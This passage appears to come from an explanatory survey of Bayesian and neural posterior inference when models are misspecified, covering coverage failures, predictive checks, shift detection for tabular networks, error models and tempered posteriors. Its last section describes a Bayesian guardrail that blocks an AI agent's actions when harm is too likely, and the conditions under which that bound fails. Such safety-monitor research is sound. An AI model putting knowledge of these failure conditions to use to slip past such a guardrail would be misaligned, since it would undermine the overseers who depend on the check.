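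MCMC returns the same posterior, because it evaluates the prior and the likelihood of the actual data at each proposed value of the mean. The network instead applies a learned function from the two summaries to a posterior, without evaluating a likelihood. Nearly all its training examples had a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.2. When the standard deviation is 3, the network might ignore it, as exact Bayes does, but it might also widen the posterior or shift it in either direction.

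*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for this kind of inference, draws the same contrast. A converged MCMC run returns the assumed model's posterior even if the model is poor, so a scientist who knows that the simulator is imperfect can still interpret the result as a statement about the simulator. A network's output may have no such interpretation, because it may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of that model.

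The clearest evidence for this difference comes from *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), by Schmitt and colleagues, who gave the same data to a network and an MCMC sampler. The two posteriors were almost identical when the simulator was correct but differed considerably when it was wrong. The network's inferences worsened gradually as the simulator moved further from the truth.

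Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) investigated how misspecification affects neural methods. In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) cite that study and work by Schmitt and colleagues as evidence that networks often give overconfident or misleading posteriors when they have to extrapolate. But they also cite a theorem that neural posterior estimation can be about as accurate as exact inference, given enough simulations and provided that the simulations cover the observed summaries.

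### How overconfident the posteriors become

Kelly and colleagues measured coverage in two artificial problems, using 20,000 simulations per dataset and 100 repetitions. In one, the model assumed 200 draws from a Weibull distribution with an unknown shape parameter. A Weibull distribution produces only positive numbers, but 5% of the test values came from a normal distribution around −1. The target shape, about 0.79, was the one that best matched the expected mean and variance. The summaries also included the smallest value, which was negative and therefore impossible under the model. Exact Bayes would have no posterior for these summaries, but the network still returned one.

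The other problem had six time series with 1,000 steps each, and the test data contained a small constant drift that the model did not include. The table gives results for the size of the noise, whose true value was 0.1. For both problems, Kelly and colleagues also tried two ways of concentrating training on simulations that resembled the observed data.

| Network | Weibull shape: average error | Weibull shape: coverage of 95% intervals | Noise size: average error | Noise size: coverage of 95% intervals |
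|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 1.01 | 0% | 0.40 | 100% |
| Trained near the data, method 1 | 0.38 | 17% | 0.06 | 15% |
| Trained near the data, method 2 | 0.33 | 19% | 0.10 | 50% |

The standard network's Weibull intervals never contained the target. Its time-series intervals always did, but it had apparently learned almost nothing about the noise. Its average error was 0.40 and its root-mean-square error was 0.49. The prior for the noise was uniform between 0 and 1, and a network that ignored the data and returned this prior would have exactly the same errors.

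The likely cause is that a broad prior produces extreme simulations, such as time series that explode, and these can dominate the training loss. Kelly and colleagues cite a detailed neuron model in which 99.98% of simulations from the prior had undefined features. Once training concentrated on relevant simulations, the network did use the data and its errors in the time series fell sharply, but its intervals became overconfident. High coverage under misspecification can therefore be simply the result of a very wide posterior.

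*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) tested neural posterior estimation on four further problems, with 100,000 simulations for training and 1,000 test observations each. The test observations came from altered simulations, so the true parameters were known. The paper's calibration score summarises the difference between actual and stated coverage across all credibility levels. Zero is ideal, and negative scores indicate overconfidence. If the score is a simple average of these differences, regions that never contained the true parameters would score −0.5.

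| Simulator | What differs in the test data | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Cells in and around a tumour | Cells are missing from the tumour's core | −0.44 |
| Epidemic | 5% of weekend infections appear on Monday instead | −0.45 |
| Swinging pendulum | Measurement noise is 20%, not 5% | −0.45 |
| Light from stars | The stars belong to a metal-poor group, unlike the training prior | −0.29 |

Three of the four scores are close to the worst possible, even though the change to the epidemic data was small. The simulator never produces a weekly reporting pattern, which may explain the large effect.

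Exact Bayesian updating with the simulator's wrong noise level could produce the pendulum score. The noise is four times what the simulator assumes, so an exact posterior would be about a quarter as wide as it should be. For two parameters and a roughly normal posterior, the 95% region would contain the true values only about 17% of the time, and the score would be about −0.44. The network's score was −0.45 and its parameter estimates were accurate, so it probably came close to the exact posterior under the simulator's assumptions. O'Callaghan and colleagues report no exact posteriors for the other problems, so the overconfidence measured there could come from the simulator's error, the network's, or both.

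*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) found that estimators could be overconfident even with a large simulation budget. Ensembles had consistently higher coverage than single networks, as one would expect if averaging widens the posterior, but some ensembles were still overconfident.

Coverage is much harder to check on real observations. With tabular data, users can hold back some labelled rows and measure the loss on them, but simulator parameters often have no directly observed values to compare with. Kelly and colleagues fitted a tumour growth model to daily measurements from four mice. The true parameters are unknown, so the researchers could only simulate new growth curves from each posterior and compare them with the measured ones. The standard network's curves were moderately further from the data than the best method's for two mice, and about three times as far for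 the other two.

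## How can misfit be detected, and what reduces the damage?

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so the posterior cannot show that all of them fit the data badly. It would be the same if every hypothesis made the data a trillion times less probable. To detect misfit, someone has to compare the data with what the model predicts.

### Would the model generate data like these?

A predictive check makes this comparison by simulation. It generates many datasets from the fitted model and calculates a statistic for each. The predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data. If the statistic measures misfit, a low p-value means that the model rarely generates data that fit as badly as the real data.

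Suppose the model allows only coins that land heads one third or two thirds of the time, and 1,000 flips give 500 heads. The posterior is 50% for each coin, the same as before the first flip. A posterior predictive check simulates a dataset by picking one of the two coins at random and flipping it 1,000 times. The number of heads is then close to 333 or 667, with a standard deviation of 15. The real count is more than 11 standard deviations from both, and a one-third coin would produce 500 or more heads with probability about 10⁻²⁷.

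The check works only with a suitable statistic. If the statistic is the number of heads, about half of the simulated datasets have at least 500, so the p-value is 0.5 and the check detects no misfit. A better statistic is the distance between the number of heads and the number expected from the simulated coin. This distance is 167 for the real data but rarely above 30 for simulated data. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) points out that the choice of statistic determines which aspects of the data a check can test. If heads and tails strictly alternate for 100 flips, a model with coins of every bias passes any check on the number of heads but fails a check on the number of changes between heads and tails, which is 99 in the real data and about 50 in typical simulations.

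Using the same data to fit a model and to check it can hide misfit. Suppose a normal model has an unknown mean with a flat prior, and the test statistic is the average of the observations. Averages of data simulated from the fitted model are centred on the observed average, so the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data are. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) avoids this by fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it against another.

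A misfit can produce a very low p-value and still barely affect predictions. If a coin lands heads 35% of the time, 35,000 heads in 100,000 flips are also 11 standard deviations from the number expected if the chance of heads were one third. But forecasting one third for this coin adds only 0.0006 nats per flip to the expected log loss, about a hundredth of what the same forecast adds for a fair coin. With enough data, a check will reject almost any false model, including one that predicts well.

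### Checking a model that only makes forecasts

These checks need hypotheses to simulate from, but a language model only provides forecasts of the next token (a word or part of a word). Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, get around this by letting the model continue the dataset. As in the earlier method for recovering a network's prior, a long continuation takes the place of a hypothesis. Their generative predictive p-value takes four steps:

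1. Give the model some examples and let it generate more.
2. With the extended set as context, let it generate a simulated dataset.
3. Compare the model's log loss on the simulated dataset with its log loss on real examples that it has not seen.
4. Repeat many times and report how often the simulated loss is at least as high as the real one.

They prove that this equals the ordinary posterior predictive p-value if the continuations are infinitely long and the model's forecasts come from a suitable Bayesian model. They leave the error from finite continuations to future work.

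A simpler version takes less computation because it skips the first step and scores both datasets using only the original examples as context. But it can miss misfit. In the two-coin model, exact Bayes forecasts 50% after 500 heads and 500 tails, so every dataset of 1,000 further flips has the same log loss of 693 nats, and the simpler version cannot distinguish them. In the full version, the first 100 imagined flips typically put one side about 33 flips ahead, which gives odds of billions to one for one coin. The full version then detects the misfit, because under that coin 1,000 real flips with 500 heads have a loss of 752 nats, while simulated datasets average 637 with a standard deviation of 10.

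A trained network might not continue the sequence as exact Bayes would, since training barely constrains its forecasts after 1,000 fair-looking flips. If it kept forecasting 50%, it would correctly pass both versions of the check, because it would generate data like the real data. The check tests the model that the network's behaviour implies, which may differ from the model that generated its training data.

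Jesson and colleagues tested whether low p-values identify tasks that a model cannot do. The language model Llama-2 7B could classify film reviews as positive or negative and sort news by topic. It barely beat guessing when judging whether two medical questions mean the same or whether one sentence follows from another. The full version separated the two groups of tasks better than chance at every threshold they tried. They also trained small transformers on random curves and on images of house numbers, and the p-values distinguished these kinds of data from unfamiliar curves, handwritten digits and photographs.

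Across these tests, the full version with a threshold of 0.05 was generally the most accurate. It missed fewer of the tasks a model could not do, while the version that needs less compute raised fewer false alarms. The language tests used only 20 repetitions, so a p-value below 0.05 meant no simulated dataset had a loss as high as the real dataset's.

The p-value is one-sided, so it can miss underconfidence. If a model predicts more noise than the data contain, the real examples have a lower loss than the simulated ones. The p-value is then close to one, and the test does not flag the misfit.

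### Making a network disagree with itself

Predictive checks on a classifier need real examples with known labels. A hospital that uses a prior-data fitted network (PFN) to predict diagnoses may not learn the correct diagnoses for months, and meanwhile its new patients may differ from those in the labelled table. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes CALD, a warning system that needs no labels for the new rows.

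CALD uses an anchor set of labelled rows from the familiar population. It briefly retrains the network's decoder, the last layers, which turn an internal description of each row into label probabilities. The decoder is retrained to predict the anchor rows correctly while contradicting the network's original predictions on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, these goals conflict, and the loss on the anchor rows stays high. If the new rows are different enough, the decoder can change its predictions for them without making those for the anchor rows worse, so a low anchor loss is a warning sign that the new rows differ from the familiar population.

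CALD sets its alarm threshold by first running the same procedure on batches known to come from the familiar population. It raises an alarm if the anchor loss for a new batch is below, for example, the 5th percentile of these reference values. With *K* reference batches and a cut-off of α, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed is at most α + 1/(*K* + 1). For 50 batches and a cut-off of 5%, this is about 7%. The bound holds only if the settings are fixed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rates for their main results using data they knew had shifted, so the bound does not cover those results, though a fixed rate performed about as well on average.

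They tested CALD with TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets, half ordinary tables and half images or text that other networks had converted into columns of numbers. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Seven shifts were harmful and seven were not. The table shows the average alarm rate in each group for CALD and three of the 15 simpler detectors they tried.

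| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---:|---:|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Network's confidence in its top label | 95% | 55% |
| Distance to the nearest familiar rows | 86% | 86% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (another distance measure) | 65% | 39% |

With TabICL, CALD has the best combination of the five, but its advantage over monitoring confidence is modest. It also raises many false alarms. On a dataset about diabetes patients, the network was 2.3 points more accurate on the shifted data, yet CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time. The anchor loss can respond to any change in the rows, whereas accuracy changes only if the shift makes the rows the network gets wrong more or less common.

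By the main theorem, the anchor loss is lower on average when the shift is severe enough. Nguyen and colleagues estimated this condition on ten of their datasets and report that it held on none. When they measured the conflict between the two training goals directly, it was weaker for shifted rows on nine of the ten datasets, as the theory predicts. The two datasets where this difference was smallest or reversed were also the two where CALD's signal nearly vanished. The experiments therefore support the proposed mechanism, but the theorem does not explain CALD's success on these datasets.

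CALD cannot detect a change in how the labels depend on the columns if the columns look the same, and neither can any other method without new labels. It also compares new rows only with the labelled ones. If the whole table comes from a process outside the PFN's training prior, the reference batches do too, so CALD cannot detect the misfit. Detecting it requires a test on held-back labelled rows.

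### Training on data that drift

One way to reduce the damage is to include the expected changes in the training prior. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) did this for changes over time in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. They generated each synthetic table from a system of causes and effects, and used a second such system to change the first one's parameters over time. The original TabPFN assumes that the process generating the data stays the same, while the new version assumes that it changes in one of the ways the second system can produce.

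On CALD's 14 datasets, this did not close the gap between familiar and shifted data. Nguyen and colleagues report that accuracy on the shifted data was 1.4 points lower on average than with the standard prior, and 2.2 points lower for the harmful shifts. All the harmful shifts remained harmful. The comparison is harsh because many of these shifts are not changes over time. For example, one of the datasets that got worse involves a change in picture style. Earlier experiments showed that training on more diverse tasks can help a network outside its training set, but this result suggests that adding one kind of variety may not help with another.

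### Supplying the prior in the prompt

A network's prior normally stays fixed after training. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained transformers to infer the prior from the prompt instead. Each prompt contained 20 small datasets from related tasks, followed by examples from the task of interest. Changing the related datasets changes the prior without retraining the network.

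In one experiment, each task was a set of eight slopes drawn from a normal distribution around a common mean. In training, the mean ranged from −8 to 8. The network could estimate the mean from the related datasets, and its forecasts closely matched those of a Bayesian method that did the same calculation explicitly.

When the mean was outside the training range and the task had few examples, the network came closer to the ideal forecast than the explicit method did. The explicit method assigns zero prior probability to means above 8, so its estimate could not exceed 8 even if the true mean were 12. The network had no such hard limit. After training on light-tailed slope distributions, it also handled moderately heavy tails, but its forecasts deteriorated when the tails were so heavy that the variance was undefined.

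Zhu and colleagues also predicted air temperatures in ERA5, a global climate dataset, using two related datasets from the same region at other times. The table gives the log loss (lower is better), which can be negative for a continuous quantity such as temperature.

| Training and test data | No related datasets | Two related datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both from throughout 2019 | −2.02 | −2.33 |
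| Trained on 2019, tested on 2020 | −2.00 | −2.31 |
| Trained on early 2019, tested on late 2019 | −0.39 | 7.13 |

The related datasets improved the forecasts when the training data covered all the seasons, but when the test data came from unfamiliar seasons, they raised the average squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. Validation data from the last two weeks of the training period did not reveal this problem, because the related datasets still improved the log loss there, from −1.28 to −2.06. A version designed to ignore the order of the related datasets was harmed much less, but it also forecast the unfamiliar seasons better without them.

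This method replaces the assumption that one fixed prior suits every task with two others: that the related datasets share a prior with the new task, and that what they reveal about that prior is the same as in training. The second assumption failed when the seasons changed.

### Adding an error model to a simulator

A simulator may misrepresent how parameters produce data, and a better prior cannot fix that. O'Callaghan and colleagues add an error model, which describes how real observations differ from the simulator's output. They assume the errors are normally distributed and learn their size and correlations from 10,000 real observations whose parameters are unknown. To fit the error model, they minimize the KL divergence between the real data and the data generated by the simulator with errors added. They then retrain the posterior network on simulations that include these errors.

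The table gives calibration scores for the four test problems from the previous section. Zero is ideal, and negative scores indicate overconfidence. The fixed error model, an earlier method, specifies the errors in advance. The learned errors in the last column can vary with the simulator's parameters.

| Simulator | No error model | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cells in and around a tumour | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
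| Epidemic | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Swinging pendulum | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Light from stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The fixed model worked well on the first two problems, where its assumed errors were suitable, but left the posterior overconfident on the others. The learned model removed the overconfidence on all four, although it made the pendulum posterior too wide. It needs many observations, and coverage was poor when there were very few.

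Even unlimited observations would not remove the need to choose an error model. If a scale reads 2 kg too high, the measurements alone cannot show whether the scale is wrong or the objects are heavier. O'Callaghan and colleagues choose the form of the errors in advance. They assume normal errors with a mean of zero, so the model can treat a constant offset only as extra noise or as a change in the parameters. The simulator no longer has to be exactly right, as long as the chosen family of errors includes the real discrepancy.

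A single dataset provides much less information about the errors. For this case, Kelly and colleagues use an existing method that assumes most summaries of the data are nearly right and a few may be badly wrong. It searches for summaries that the simulator could have produced and that are close to the observed ones, then averages the network's posteriors for them. It also indicates which observed summaries the simulator cannot reproduce.

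The researchers combined the error method with their two ways of concentrating training near the data, which on their own had left the intervals overconfident. In the Weibull problem, the error method alone had an average error of 4.60 in the shape, and its 95% intervals contained the target in 30% of datasets. The combinations reduced the average error to 0.05 and raised coverage to 98% and 85%. In the time-series problem, the combinations had average errors of 0.01 or less and coverage of 100% and 98%. Both parts were therefore necessary. The target in the Weibull problem did not depend on the smallest value, so the researchers had already decided to disregard this summary.

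### One network for every learning rate

Tempering gives the evidence less weight but doesn't identify what is wrong with the model. This weight is called the learning rate, and changing it normally requires a new calculation. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, train one network that takes both the data and the learning rate as inputs and returns the tempered posterior in a single pass.

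One of their training methods reweights ordinary simulations. A simulation with parameters θ and data *x* occurs in proportion to prior(θ) × *p*(*x*|θ). Giving it the weight *p*(*x*|θ)^(η−1) turns this into prior(θ) × *p*(*x*|θ)^η, the tempered posterior up to a constant. At η = 0.5, a simulation with a likelihood of 0.01 gets a weight of 10, and one with a likelihood of 0.0001 gets 100. Lower values of η make the weights more unequal, and a few simulations can dominate the training. The other method generates new training pairs from an approximate tempered distribution, which avoids the weights but takes more computation and adds errors of its own.

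On four standard test problems, the results were broadly comparable to those of slower methods that run a separate calculation for each dataset and rate, but worse for complicated posteriors and extreme rates. Sun and colleagues also fitted a model of a neuron's voltage to real recordings, using 10,000 simulations. The posteriors for most of the eight parameters hardly changed between rates of 0.1, 1 and 2. Sun and colleagues describe this as stability, but if the data had determined a parameter well, lowering the rate from 1 to 0.1 should have made its posterior about three times as wide. Either the recordings contained little information about most of the parameters, or the network had not fully learned the effect of the rate.

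This correction assumes that a single number, the learning rate, can compensate for the misfit. Someone still has to choose that rate, and as earlier sections showed, lowering it widens the posterior without moving the best-fitting hypothesis. Sun and colleagues also warn that weighting cannot supply the kinds of simulations that the simulator never produces. A network that has to extrapolate to the real data may therefore be wrong at every learning rate.

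### A bound on the probability of harm

Another approach keeps the posterior unchanged but makes decisions more cautious. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if it is too likely to cause harm. Each hypothesis about the world gives its own probability of harm, and the average of these probabilities can be too low if the true hypothesis gives a much higher one than the others.

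Their first result, for independent data, concerns the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, this hypothesis predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true hypothesis does. The result does not specify how much data is enough.

The second result also covers data that are not independent. The method ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small chosen number. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at every step no higher than the highest one predicted by the hypotheses kept.

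Suppose three hypotheses have posteriors of 70%, 25% and 5% and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 60%. The averaged forecast is 4.2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action. If each hypothesis had a prior of one third and δ is 0.1, then α must be below 0.033. The third hypothesis stays in the set, so the bound is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action.

The proof uses the earlier result that the expected odds against a true hypothesis never grow. The chance that the true hypothesis's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. If it never falls that far, the posterior stays above α, which keeps the hypothesis in the set, so the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true hypothesis's.

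The guarantee can make the guardrail extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among ten actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, including the true one, so a 90% guarantee required α below about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the averaged forecast, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

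Both results assume that the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero. Suppose harm occurs whenever a fair coin lands heads, but the two hypotheses are again that the probability of heads is one third or two thirds. With α set to 0.04, the second result would guarantee that the bound holds with a probability of nearly 92% if either hypothesis were true. But once there have been five more tails than heads, the posterior of the two-thirds hypothesis falls to 3% and that hypothesis drops out of the set. The bound on harm is then one third, although the true probability is one half. This happens within 1,000 flips in about 87% of runs, and is certain to happen eventually. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the bound is too low from the start, because neither hypothesis gives harm a probability above two thirds.

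The bound can fail even if the learner settles on the best-fitting hypothesis, because that hypothesis can underestimate harm, as in both coin examples. Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but leaves less prior probability for each. The guarantee then requires a smaller α, which keeps more hypotheses in the set and can make the guardrail block more actions that are harmless. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether bounds could rely on partial explanations of the data, so that no single hypothesis would have to describe the whole world correctly.
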